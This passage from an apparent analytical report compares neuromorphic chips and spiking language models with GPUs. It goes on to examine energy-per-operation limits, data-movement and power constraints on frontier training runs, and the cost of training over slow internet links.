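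This is real learning on a neuromorphic chip, but the task is a beginner's exercise in which the program sees four numbers and chooses between two pushes. GPUs are made to process large matrices, so the task uses almost none of their capacity. *All On-Board* mentions a run with standard software on an Nvidia V100S that used about a thousand times as much energy as Loihi 2, but does not present it as a formal comparison because the simulation and the number format differed. Neither figure helps predict the results for a network of a billion weights.

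According to Katti and colleagues, most neuromorphic processors still depend on training elsewhere, which keeps the chips simple and lets engineers use mature software.

### What the main systems have done

IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip has a million digital neurons and 256 million synapses, and draws about 65 milliwatts. In 2016 IBM researchers ran networks on it that classified images and speech at 1,200 to 2,600 frames a second. They had trained the networks on conventional hardware, restricting the weights to values that the chip could hold. Katti and colleagues report that TrueNorth performs 400 billion synaptic operations a second per watt. An H100 can do about 14 times as many 8-bit operations per watt at its peak, so TrueNorth's design would be more efficient only if its neurons were silent most of the time. This comparison is rough because the chips are separated by almost a decade of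 improvement in chip-making and perform different kinds of operation.

IBM's next major digital design moved away from spikes. NorthPole, from 2023, does low-precision matrix arithmetic in 256 cores and keeps all its weights in 224 megabytes of memory spread among them. On ResNet-50, an image classification network with about 25 million weights, IBM reported that NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100 GPU. This is one of the fairer comparisons in the field, because the task is standard and the two chips were made with comparable manufacturing processes. NorthPole can run networks but cannot train them. Its efficiency is better evidence for Mead's point about keeping data close to the arithmetic than for imitating neurons.

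*Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) charts neuromorphic progress by number of neurons, and leaves out NorthPole because neurons are not its basic computing units. The University of Manchester's SpiNNaker has 235 million neurons, and a machine built from Loihi 2 chips has 1.15 billion. An announced system based on SpiNNaker's successor, SpiNNaker2, would have 5.2 billion.

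The original SpiNNaker links about a million simple processor cores to simulate living nerve tissue. In 2019 its builders ran a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, in real time, twice as fast as the best published GPU simulation at the time. Researchers later ran the same model faster than real time on ordinary server processors. The model did not learn a task, so the result matters for neuroscience but provides little evidence about machine intelligence.

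Intel's Loihi chips have done best at control and at certain optimisation problems. In 2024 researchers at Delft University of Technology flew a small drone with a spiking network of 28,800 neurons on the first Loihi. The network turned signals from a camera that reports only changes in brightness into steering commands 200 times a second. Running it added 7 to 12 milliwatts to the chip's idle power of just under a watt. The researchers had trained the network's vision layers on recorded camera data and its control layer in a simulator before loading it onto the chip. A drone suits such hardware because it has one stream of input and a small battery.

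Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, draws at most 2,600 watts, and can do up to 20 quadrillion operations a second by Intel's figures. Five H100 GPUs would run at about the same speed, based on the peak that Katti and colleagues list, and would draw 3,500 watts. GPT-3 would not fit on Hala Point even if each weight took only one synapse.

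The table shows the peak figures that Katti and colleagues collected.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Power | Trillion operations a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 33.9 | 2.26 W | 15 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 4.6 | 0.72 W | 6.4 |
| HERMES, low precision | 63.1 | 6.49 W | 9.76 |
| HERMES, high precision | 16.1 | 6.49 W | 2.48 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,958 | 700 W | 5.65 |

About 117 Loihi 2 chips would match the peak speed Nvidia quotes for one H100, and they would draw 264 watts. Nvidia's figure assumes that half the weights are zero and that the chip skips them. On dense networks the H100 runs at half that speed, so Loihi 2 would be about five times as efficient. That is a useful advantage, but far smaller than the thousandfold gains reported on tiny tasks. These are all peak speeds, which users don't reach in practice on any of these chips.

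The large Chinese systems have similar aims. Tsinghua University's Tianjic, a hybrid chip that runs both ordinary and spiking networks, steered a self-balancing bicycle in 2019. In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 watts. The university said it had run a DeepSeek model on the machine for reasoning and writing. DeepSeek-V3 has several times as many weights as Darwin Monkey has synapses, so this was probably a much smaller DeepSeek model that had been trained on GPUs.

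### Language models

Language models are the hardest test for brain-like chips because they need a great many weights and people want them to answer quickly. Most spiking language models of 2025 and 2026 have run on GPUs.

*SpikingBrain* (2025) describes two spiking language models, one with 7 billion weights and the other, a mixture of experts, with 76 billion. To train them, a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX and no neuromorphic chips. The group continued training existing language models, which took less than 2% of the data needed to train from scratch. The resulting models performed as well as many open-source Transformers. The work shows that a spiking design can work at this size and that Chinese GPUs can train one.

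In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), from the same group, converted Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into a spiking design with 5 billion weights. The language model took about 4,700 hours of Nvidia A100 GPU time and kept on average more than 95% of Qwen3-4B's performance on general tests. The conversion used 14 billion tokens of text in its main training stage. Alibaba reports that it trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, roughly 2,600 times as many, so nearly all of the model's knowledge comes from the original training in a data centre.

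Much of the gain in SpikingBrain2.0 comes from looking back at only part of the text, which has little to do with spikes. An ordinary Transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones. On GPUs, this change lets the new model begin answering a 4-million-token input ten times sooner than the original. For neuromorphic chips, Pan and colleagues turn each 8-bit activation into a sequence of positions that can each hold a spike, and about 64% of them stay empty. This lowers performance by 0.69%. They estimate that the hardware would take 70.6% less area than a conventional 8-bit design and use a little over half as much power. These savings would be worthwhile, but they come from a simulation, not a finished chip.

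The neurons are also simpler than leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Pan and colleagues explain that the latter's full behaviour, including resets and dependence on past voltages, is poorly suited to large-scale training. Designers of large spiking models therefore remove much of it so that GPUs can train the models efficiently. The result is close to an ordinary network that uses whole numbers and converts them into sequences of pulses at the end.

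Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came closer to running a language model on neuromorphic hardware in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. Their model has 370 million weights, each of which is −1, 0 or +1 times a common scale, so the chip can add, subtract or skip where a GPU would multiply. The model keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates with each new token, whereas a Transformer compares each new token with all earlier ones. The model was trained on GPUs. The team implemented one block of it on one Loihi 2 chip and estimated the performance of the whole model. The table compares these estimates, for texts of 16,000 tokens, with measurements on an H100 and on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for devices such as robots.

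| Hardware and model | Writing: tokens a second | Writing: millijoules per token | Reading: tokens a second | Reading: millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million weights (estimate) | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| H100, the same model | 13.5 | 9,800 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
| Jetson, Qwen with 500 million weights | 12.6 | 1,200 | 3,617 | 5.3 |

In the experiment shown in the table, Loihi 2 is about three times as fast as either GPU and uses a third as much energy as the Jetson when writing one token at a time for one user. When reading a long text, the H100 uses a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2 because it can process many tokens at once.

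The comparison favors Loihi 2 in two ways. First, the H100 result is suspiciously slow. An H100 can read all 370 million weights from memory, at two bytes each, in about 0.22 milliseconds, which would allow some 4,500 tokens a second, more than 300 times what the test recorded. The software or the small size of the job probably held the GPU back. Second, the models differ in quality. On six multiple-choice tests, the model for Loihi 2 averaged 39.8%, while the Qwen model that ran on the Jetson averaged 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how Qwen's developers trained it, and describe their own work as in progress.

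NorthPole has gone furthest. In 2024 IBM ran a language model of 3 billion weights across 16 NorthPole cards and reported less than a millisecond per token, with large gains in speed and energy efficiency over several GPUs. That lead could be smaller against a GPU server set up to serve many users at once rather than to answer one as fast as possible. Keeping every weight on the chip also limits the size of the model. Sixteen cards have about 3.6 billion bytes of memory in total, against 80 billion on a single H100. A model the size of GPT-3 would need nearly 400 cards even at four bits per weight, and more to hold the conversations in progress.

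### The Peking University chip

The most widely reported result of 2026 came from a team led by Yang Yuchao at Peking University. The team said its chip reconstructed the surface of a brain 50 to 478 times faster than an Nvidia GPU, according to a South China Morning Post article of 4 July, *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026).

Doctors and researchers use a scan to build a mesh of a patient's folded cortex, for instance to plan surgery. In the team's approach, a small network computes the direction and speed at which each point of a closed surface should move, and a solver moves the points in many small steps until the surface fits the folds. The steps must be small enough to give accurate results without wasting time. A conventional solver therefore tries a step, estimates the error, and retries with a smaller one if the error exceeds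 a set tolerance.

The chip does this search using conductance drift, which is usually a flaw in phase-change memory. A cell's conductance represents the size of the step, and carefully timed pulses make it drift predictably until the step is small enough (Maier, *Turning a Flaw into Feature*, 2026). Other cells in the same material store the network's weights at up to 16 levels and do the multiplications. The arrays cover 0.28 square millimetres (Peking University, *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain*, 2026) and run at a low clock speed of 50 megahertz.

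Maier also gives run times, from which it is possible to see where the range of speed-ups comes from.

| Error tolerance | Chip | A100 GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ (most accurate) | 426 milliseconds | 21 seconds | about 50 |
| 10⁻¹ (least accurate) | 3.8 milliseconds | 1.8 seconds | about 480 |

The 478-fold advantage over Nvidia's A100 GPU applies at the loosest setting. At the strictest, the advantage is about a tenth as large, which is still large. According to its abstract, *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (*Science*, 2026) bases this comparison on both hardware measurements and simulations, so nobody timed a complete physical system from scan to mesh. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and faster GPUs have come out since. Compared with other specialised chips for this calculation, the memristor design was 3.8 to 36 times faster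 and used 12 to 25 times less power.

The network inside is tiny, with weight matrices from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128. The largest has 16,384 weights, so the example layer of a million weights would fill about 61 of them. A GPU can't make much use of its thousands of arithmetic units on matrices this small, particularly when each step has to wait for the one before. In Maier's account, engineers program the weights into the cells, and the chip then uses them for inference. The device is unusually clever engineering for one kind of calculation, and Maier says that general workloads of this type still run on conventional digital hardware.

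Peking University claimed in a headline that the chip matches the speed of the human brain. The claim rests on one round of the calculation taking 2.12 milliseconds, below the 10-millisecond target that the team based on the pace of neural activity. That speed doesn't show what a chip can learn or understand. The Indian Express' *How Chinese researchers just mapped human brain 478 times faster* reports a better description from researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre, who likened the design to processing milk on the farm instead of trucking it to a factory. The advantage of moving less data is greatest for small networks, because a large network has to spread its weights over many arrays and move results between them.

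### What scaling up would take

Kudithipudi and colleagues support the field in their *Nature* review, and some of them work for Intel or for SpiNNcloud, the company that sells SpiNNaker2. They still describe a substantial gap between today's demonstrations and systems that solve real problems at the necessary size, speed and energy use. They also concede that engineers could get the same advantages without imitating the brain, although they think starting from evolution's solutions is quicker.

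Kudithipudi and colleagues ask for chips that exploit sparsity, both in how often neurons fire and in how many connections they have. Communication should happen only when there is something to send, without a central clock, and the wiring between neurons should be able to change as the system works. Systems also need to mix different kinds of processor and memory, and new memory devices have to last longer and vary less. The field reports its progress in neurons, but Kudithipudi and colleagues ask whether neurons and synapses are the right building blocks, since biological detail does not always help performance.

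Software is at least as large an obstacle. A network written in PyTorch, a popular programming tool, can run on almost any GPU without the programmer knowing how the chip works. Neuromorphic chips differ so much that a program for one often has to be rewritten for another, and the field has no equivalent of the tools that optimise a large model or spread it over a cloud service. Many prototypes are also available only inside individual laboratories.

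The field also lacks agreed tests and an obvious application. Researchers report whichever of energy, delay or accuracy favours their chip, and Kudithipudi and colleagues doubt that any one of these is informative alone. They consider their field worse placed than quantum computing, where investors can point to a mathematical argument that a quantum computer would factor large numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary machine. Neuromorphic computing has no such theorem for an important problem, and investors have been less persuaded by the brain as proof that efficient intelligence is possible.

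Some neuromorphic researchers hope for an "AlexNet moment", a result clear enough to attract money and people to the field. They note that AlexNet needed only two GPUs, so a small neuromorphic system might be enough to produce such a result. One test would be whether a neuromorphic chip, without a GPU, could train a network of AlexNet's size on the same images and reach a similar error using less energy. The published learning on Loihi 2 is far from this, since the task was balancing a pole, which needs very few weights. Matching AlexNet would still leave the chips far behind the GPUs of 2026, so it would be more informative to measure whether the error kept falling as engineers added chips and data.

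Brain-like chips are closer to competing with GPUs at running networks than at training them. A convincing result would be a model of several billion weights, running on neuromorphic hardware, that scored as well as Qwen3-4B and used much less energy per token than a current GPU server with good software and full batches. The researchers would have to measure the power of the whole machine, including memory and cooling. An advantage that held only when serving a single user would still matter for robots, hearing aids and phones. Katti and colleagues expect the chips to be used first in such devices, and think data centres are unlikely to install racks of them beside Nvidia's GPUs in the near future.

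## Whether energy and memory limits will force a change of hardware

Ordinary chips have been enough for the most capable networks so far, but some researchers think this cannot last. They expect that today's transistors will stop becoming more efficient, that data traffic between chips will become too heavy as training runs grow, or that electricity will run short.

### A floor under the energy of each operation

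The energy a computer needs for one useful operation has fallen from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around a picojoule in recent accelerators, and for much of that time efficiency doubled every 1.57 years. Katti and colleagues argue that this trend is flattening as transistor-based chips approach a floor of about 100 femtojoules (0.1 picojoules) per operation, and that further progress will need new devices and materials.

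Some digital chips are already below that floor. In Katti and colleagues' own comparison, Loihi 2, which uses ordinary digital transistors, does 15 trillion operations per joule, or 67 fJ each. Peddie, in *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?*, gives 22 trillion per joule, or 45 fJ each, for IBM's NorthPole. He lists NorthPole as an analogue chip, but it is digital. He also reports that Nvidia's newest GPU, Vera Rubin, does up to 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. At 100 fJ each, those operations would use 5,000 watts, at least five times the power he gives for a typical data-centre GPU.

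Much of the confusion about energy limits comes from the word "operation". Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 16 times as much energy as multiplying two 4-bit numbers, so a minimum energy per operation means little unless the precision is stated.

Katti and colleagues cite two sources for the figure. One is a 2019 commentary on memristors, Marinella and Agarwal's *Efficient reservoir computing with memristors*. The other, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, puts the limit far lower. Ho and colleagues estimate the least energy that a conventional digital chip could spend on a 4-bit operation as

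energy = (energy per transistor switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

They assume 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, each with its own wire, and a voltage between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Values in the middle of their ranges give about 0.05 fJ for the switches and about the same for the wires. A simulation across all the ranges gives a typical total of 0.2 fJ, uncertain by a factor of about five either way.

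| Chip and precision | Energy per operation |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | about 700 fJ |
| H100, 8-bit | about 350 fJ |
| Loihi 2, low precision | 67 fJ |
| NorthPole, low precision | 45 fJ |
| Estimated limit, 16-bit | 3.4 fJ |
| Estimated limit, 4-bit | 0.2 fJ |

On this estimate, the H100 could improve about 200-fold before conventional chips reached their limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* uses the same figure and adds that chips approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, could bring about a million-fold improvement.

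*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a set of slides from Sandia, the American national laboratory, gives a much more pessimistic estimate, with conventional transistors only about a factor of ten from their ultimate limit. Part of the difference may be that Sandia's figure covers only the devices themselves, whereas Ho and colleagues also count savings from simpler circuits. They calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle, when a bare multiplier might need about 4,800. The Sandia slides promote a rival method, adiabatic switching, which recovers some of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. Even so, they put the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic near the energy a brain uses each time a synapse fires.

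Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a study of AI supercomputers which found that efficiency has been improving by a factor of about 1.34 a year. At that rate a tenfold gain takes about 8 years and a 200-fold gain about 18. Transistors may therefore become a serious obstacle in the 2030s, but they are not one yet.

Ho and colleagues' limit covers arithmetic but leaves out most of the traffic to memory. Reading a 4-bit weight from separate memory chips takes about 20 picojoules today, roughly 100,000 times their estimate of the energy needed to use it once. If arithmetic approached its limit while memory stayed as it is, a chip would have to use each weight about 100,000 times per fetch for arithmetic to take as much energy as reading from memory. The energy needed to move data will therefore probably create pressure to change the hardware well before the transistors do.

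### Why a bigger run wastes more of each chip

A chip can compensate for slow memory by using each weight on a large batch of inputs, but this works less well in very large training runs. In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph worked out in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* how large a run could become before its chips spent too much time waiting for data.

They start from a rule of thumb that developers make the best use of computing when they train on about 20 tokens per weight. At six FLOP per weight per token, a network of N weights then takes

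6 × N × 20N = 120 N² FLOP.

A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would train about 13 trillion weights on 260 trillion tokens. To finish in three months, it would need 2.6 million H100s, even if every chip ran at peak speed throughout.

The trouble comes from the batch. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but beyond a certain size, the critical batch size, the extra accuracy hardly helps. In the model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the progress from one step is proportional to

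1 ÷ (1 + critical size ÷ batch size).

A batch of the critical size achieves half the greatest possible progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so twice the work brings only a third more progress. A typical critical size is assumed to be about 4 million tokens and is expected to grow slowly with the size of the run.

If the batch size stays fixed, a run with 100 times as many FLOP trains a network with ten times as many weights, and each step takes ten times as much work. But finishing in the same time requires 100 times as many chips, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

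Small pieces are inefficient because the amount of arithmetic shrinks faster than the amount of data moved. Multiplying two square matrices of side d takes about 2d³ operations but moves only 3d² numbers. The table shows the times for an H100 using 8-bit numbers, excluding start-up delays.

| Side of the matrices | Arithmetic | Moving data to and from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,792 | 5.8 microseconds | 2.9 microseconds |
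| 896 | 0.72 microseconds | 0.72 microseconds |
| 448 | 0.09 microseconds | 0.18 microseconds |

Below a side of about 900, the arithmetic units wait for memory.

More chips also have to exchange more results. If engineers split each layer's weight matrix, the chips must combine partial sums after almost every multiplication. If they give different layers to different chips, the later chips sit idle until the earlier ones have finished. Cutting the batch into smaller portions reduces this idle time. In a simple schedule with eight groups of chips in a row, the chips are idle 47% of the time with eight portions and 11% with 56. But each group then has to read its weights again for every portion. Engineers do best by combining the methods, for example by splitting the data two ways, the layers two ways and the matrices four ways to use 16 times as many chips.

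Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated these choices for H100s in groups of eight, with faster links within groups than between them. They set the limit at the size where the chips fall below 80% of the speed a single GPU can sustain.

| Hardware | Ordinary network (FLOP in three months) | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in groups of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
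| Fast links between all the chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links and delays cut tenfold | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The same simulation gave the older A100 a slightly higher limit than the H100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for an ordinary network. The H100 calculates much faster, but its memory and links did not improve as much. Backus and Mead complained about this imbalance.

A run can exceed this limit if its owner accepts idle chips, but delay sets a firmer limit. Epoch AI assumes a network of 120 layers, with four rounds of multiplication per layer in each step and at least 9 microseconds per round. Each step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, however many chips share the work, so a run can complete at most 1.8 billion steps in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is about 7 quadrillion tokens, enough to train a network with about 360 trillion weights. By the formula above, this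 training would take roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Some of the assumptions favour large runs. For example, the simulated GPUs never break down, and the model leaves out part of the work in a Transformer. The batch size is a much larger source of uncertainty. In the simplified calculation, the limit grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so doubling the batch quadruples the limit.

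### What has changed since 2024

Later research suggests that larger batches are possible. Epoch AI noted that a study published days before its own would raise the point at which efficiency drops from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, 16 times the 4 million assumed in 2024. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates from 2025 research to a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens for a training set of 2,000 trillion. That is far beyond any published run, and because the formula contains a square, an error in the extrapolation would matter a great deal.

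Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 GPUs with fast links, up from eight. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, past the 2024 limit, in which 3.7 million of these GPUs train a mixture of experts in about 100 days. The example assumes that the GPUs reach 30% of their peak speed and that engineers have already solved the problem of coordinating them within each site, so it doesn't independently confirm that a run of that size would be efficient.

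As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or so, about a fortieth of the 2024 limit. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest runs would reach the limit in a little over two years.

Recent runs do not seem to have kept that pace. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training, and that many used considerably less. A reply points out that the largest models may still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

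Developers also need their chips for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that one very large run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Capability kept improving anyway. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses figures in which OpenAI's models predicted text about equally well from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved again from GPT-5.3. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, though he mentions doubts about whether the measurements are comparable.

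In these later stages, many copies of a network often attempt tasks separately, and this work is easier to spread over chips than one enormous run. A developer that spends more of its computing this way can keep growing without approaching the data-movement limit.

Katti and colleagues make the broader claim that Transformers have been growing 240-fold every two years while memory has only doubled. GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly has over a trillion weights, so on that trend its 2025 successors would have had more than 240 trillion. The largest 2025 model with published details, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had 2 trillion. At two bytes per weight, it would fit in the memory of 50 H100s. That is expensive, but large models already run on many chips at once.

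### Electricity

A run at the 2024 limit would be hard to power on one site. Epoch AI's hypothetical cluster draws 10 gigawatts and has a peak speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP a second, so the whole site uses 0.5 picojoules per operation at peak speed. At 30% of peak speed, it uses about 1.7 picojoules per useful operation. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then use about 9 billion kilowatt-hours, or 4.3 gigawatts continuously for three months.

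No site has that much power yet. Epoch AI named Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in November 2026 (*Our latest work*), and its September ranking had put the site at about 946 megawatts. But the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a site about four and a half times as large could open in roughly 15 months. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, this comes to 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, so a company that used the whole site for one run would be close to the 2024 limit.

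After that, further growth depends on the grid. In the United States, requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. The highest-capacity American transmission lines carry 6 to 7 gigawatts, less than the 10 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects the largest training clusters to need by 2030. Companies have initially powered some sites with their own gas generators, but Epoch AI knew of no planned site that would generate more than a gigawatt off the grid. Data centres could also use about 76 gigawatts of spare grid capacity if their owners agreed to reduce consumption for about 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. Much of that power is scattered, so a company might have to link several sites by dedicated fibre.

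More efficient chips would help, but efficiency would have to improve faster than it has so far. Heffernan reports that the capacity of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5 times a year. Efficiency grows 1.34 times a year, so their power has to grow about 1.9 times. Holding a site at one gigawatt for four years while its capacity kept growing at that rate would require chips about 39 times as efficient, and the present trend gives about three times.

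A neuromorphic chip that kept Loihi 2's fivefold advantage over the H100 in peak efficiency would offset about two and a half years of growth in power use, if it could train large networks at all. GPUs have also improved since the H100.

Electricity is scarce but adds little to the cost of owning an AI chip. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 running for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would use about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price. At those prices, a chip that needed a tenth of the power but cost 20% more would not save its owner money. But if the grid connection is the limit, that chip would allow up to ten times as much computing on the site. The economic case for new hardware is strongest where companies can buy chips but can't get the power to run them.

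According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but developers cannot keep lengthening them indefinitely. If runs stop getting longer after 2027, growth will have to come from faster chips or more of them, which is another reason power matters more each year.

### Keeping memory close without imitating neurons

Chip makers have responded to these pressures by moving memory closer to ordinary arithmetic units. The H100, for example, uses stacked memory, in which stacks of memory chips connected by vertical wires sit beside the processor in the same package. The GPU industry has thus followed Boahen's advice in the 2022 debate to build in three dimensions, at least with its memory.

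Another method is to keep all the weights on the processor chip, as NorthPole does. Groq, an American company, built chips for running language models this way, and Nvidia acquired its technology. Each Groq chip has only 500 megabytes of memory but reads it at 150 trillion bytes a second, about 45 times as fast as an H100 reads its stacked memory. At its GTC conference in 2026, Nvidia announced that it would use Groq's technology as a coprocessor for Vera Rubin. Peddie quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Nvidia's own 72-GPU design "runs out of steam" at a thousand tokens a second.

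DeepSeek-V3 shows why Nvidia wants both kinds of chip. At one byte per weight, its 671 billion weights fit on nine H100s, and each token uses about 37 billion of them. Reading these takes the nine chips at least 1.2 milliseconds, so a single user could get no more than about 800 tokens a second, even with no delay between chips. Groq chips could read the same weights in less than a microsecond, but storing the whole network would take about 1,340 of them, or more than five racks of 256.

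Like NorthPole, Groq's chips keep data close to the arithmetic without using neurons or spikes. Very large training runs may do the same on GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that a big enough cluster spreads each copy of the network over so many GPUs that the weights could fit in the GPUs' small on-chip memories. The GPUs would then not have to fetch the weights from stacked memory for every portion of the batch.

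Memory and links already account for much of the progress between generations. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an Epoch AI index that estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. Each request adds about 1,000 tokens to a stored context of 262,000, so memory speed matters a lot. On this index, one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than its peak arithmetic speed would suggest. The index is a calculation, and when Epoch AI tested a GB300 with a real model, Kimi K3, it reached about half the predicted speed. The gain from GB300 to Vera Rubin is also smaller, about 2.2 times.

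Peddie thinks that Groq's technology will give Nvidia three to five years before the memory problem forces a more fundamental change. This seems to be an analyst's judgement, since he gives no calculation for it. He expects the strongest challenge to come from photonic chips, which multiply matrices with light, because they do the same dense arithmetic as a GPU. Most efficiency figures for photonic chips come from companies that have not yet sold them, and one of the most ambitious designs is not due until 2028. He agrees with Katti and colleagues that spiking chips suit mainly sensors and robots.

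### The three senses of "needed"

These limits do not suggest that intelligence is impossible on conventional hardware. A developer who reaches one can run the computation for longer, wait for better chips, or find a method that needs less computing.

Time is a more serious constraint, but brain-like chips would not obviously remove it. The limit at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP exists because layers and training steps must run in sequence on any hardware that trains a network in the usual way. Brain-like chips would also need more links between them, since each holds fewer weights. Methods that allow larger batches or fewer layers would do more to raise the limit. A learning rule that didn't require layers to run in sequence would change the argument, but only if it worked as well as backpropagation in a large network.

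For users who want very fast replies, cost has already led to a switch to digital chips with more memory close to the processor. Whether the hardware changes further depends mostly on whether companies can get enough electricity and how much more efficient GPUs become.

Several measurements would settle much of the remaining disagreement. If two successive generations of accelerator showed almost no gain in operations per joule at the same precision, Katti and colleagues would be right that the transistor trend is ending, even though their figure for the floor is wrong. Measuring the critical batch size for networks with trillions of weights would show whether the 2024 limit still holds. Large developers probably know it, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say they had to speculate because the laboratories are secretive. A published utilisation figure for a run above 10²⁸ FLOP would test their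 model directly.

Developers of rival hardware would have to show that it saves energy across the whole system, in training a network as well as in running it. If a system could train a network of several billion weights as well as a GPU cluster does, using a tenth of the energy, companies short of power would have a strong reason to switch.

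## How long training would take over slow connections

The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip doing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, roughly an H100's peak speed, would need about 16,000 years to do the same work. Finishing in 100 days would take about 58,000 such chips at full speed, or more than 190,000 at the 30% of peak that Epoch AI assumes for large runs. The objection to spreading this work across scattered home computers is that slow links would leave the machines waiting for one another nearly all the time.

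### What one exchange costs

The simplest way to spread the work is data parallelism, in which every machine needs the average of all the machines' gradients before each new step.

Machines usually compute this average by passing pieces of their gradients around a ring. With four machines, each cuts its gradient into quarters. For three rounds, each machine passes a quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on in the next round. Each machine then holds the finished total for one quarter, and three more rounds copy the finished quarters to every machine. Each machine sends six quarters in all, or one and a half gradients. With M machines, each sends 2(M − 1)/M gradients, which approaches two as M grows.

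If the machines do not overlap calculating and exchanging, the whole run takes

total time = steps × (computing time per step + 2 × weights × bits per weight ÷ bandwidth).

Adding machines shortens the computing time, because each one gets a smaller share of the batch, but it does not shorten the exchange, because each machine still has to send and receive numbers for every weight.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a system that the company Pluralis Research built for training over the internet. They estimate that an ordinary exchange would take tens of minutes over a home uplink of a few hundred megabits a second, while a whole training step in a data centre can take less than a second. The formula gives a similar answer for their own model, which has 8.6 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight and 300 megabits a second, one exchange would take about half an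 hour.

### The 5,000-year example

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a much larger example, DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. The model has 671 billion weights, so at 32 bits each, an exchange moves 2 × 671 billion × 32 ≈ 43 trillion bits over each machine's link. At 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, each exchange takes about 8.3 days, and one exchange per step would take about 5,300 years in total.

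The table repeats the calculation for faster links. The last column compares the result with a single hypothetical H100 that has enough memory for the whole network and runs at peak speed. That chip would do the arithmetic for each step in about 3.9 hours and finish the run in about 104 years.

| Bandwidth of each link | One exchange | All exchanges | Greatest possible speed-up over one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
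| 60 megabits a second | 8.3 days | 5,300 years | 0.02 |
| 1 gigabit a second | 12 hours | 320 years | 0.3 |
| 10 gigabits a second | 72 minutes | 32 years | 3 |
| 100 gigabits a second | 7 minutes | 3.2 years | 33 |

These times cover communication only. Below about 3 gigabits a second, a group of any size would be slower than the single chip, because exchanging data alone would take longer than the chip's arithmetic. Even at 100 gigabits a second, a million machines could train the network at most 33 times as fast as one. DeepSeek's actual training run took a little under two months in a data centre.

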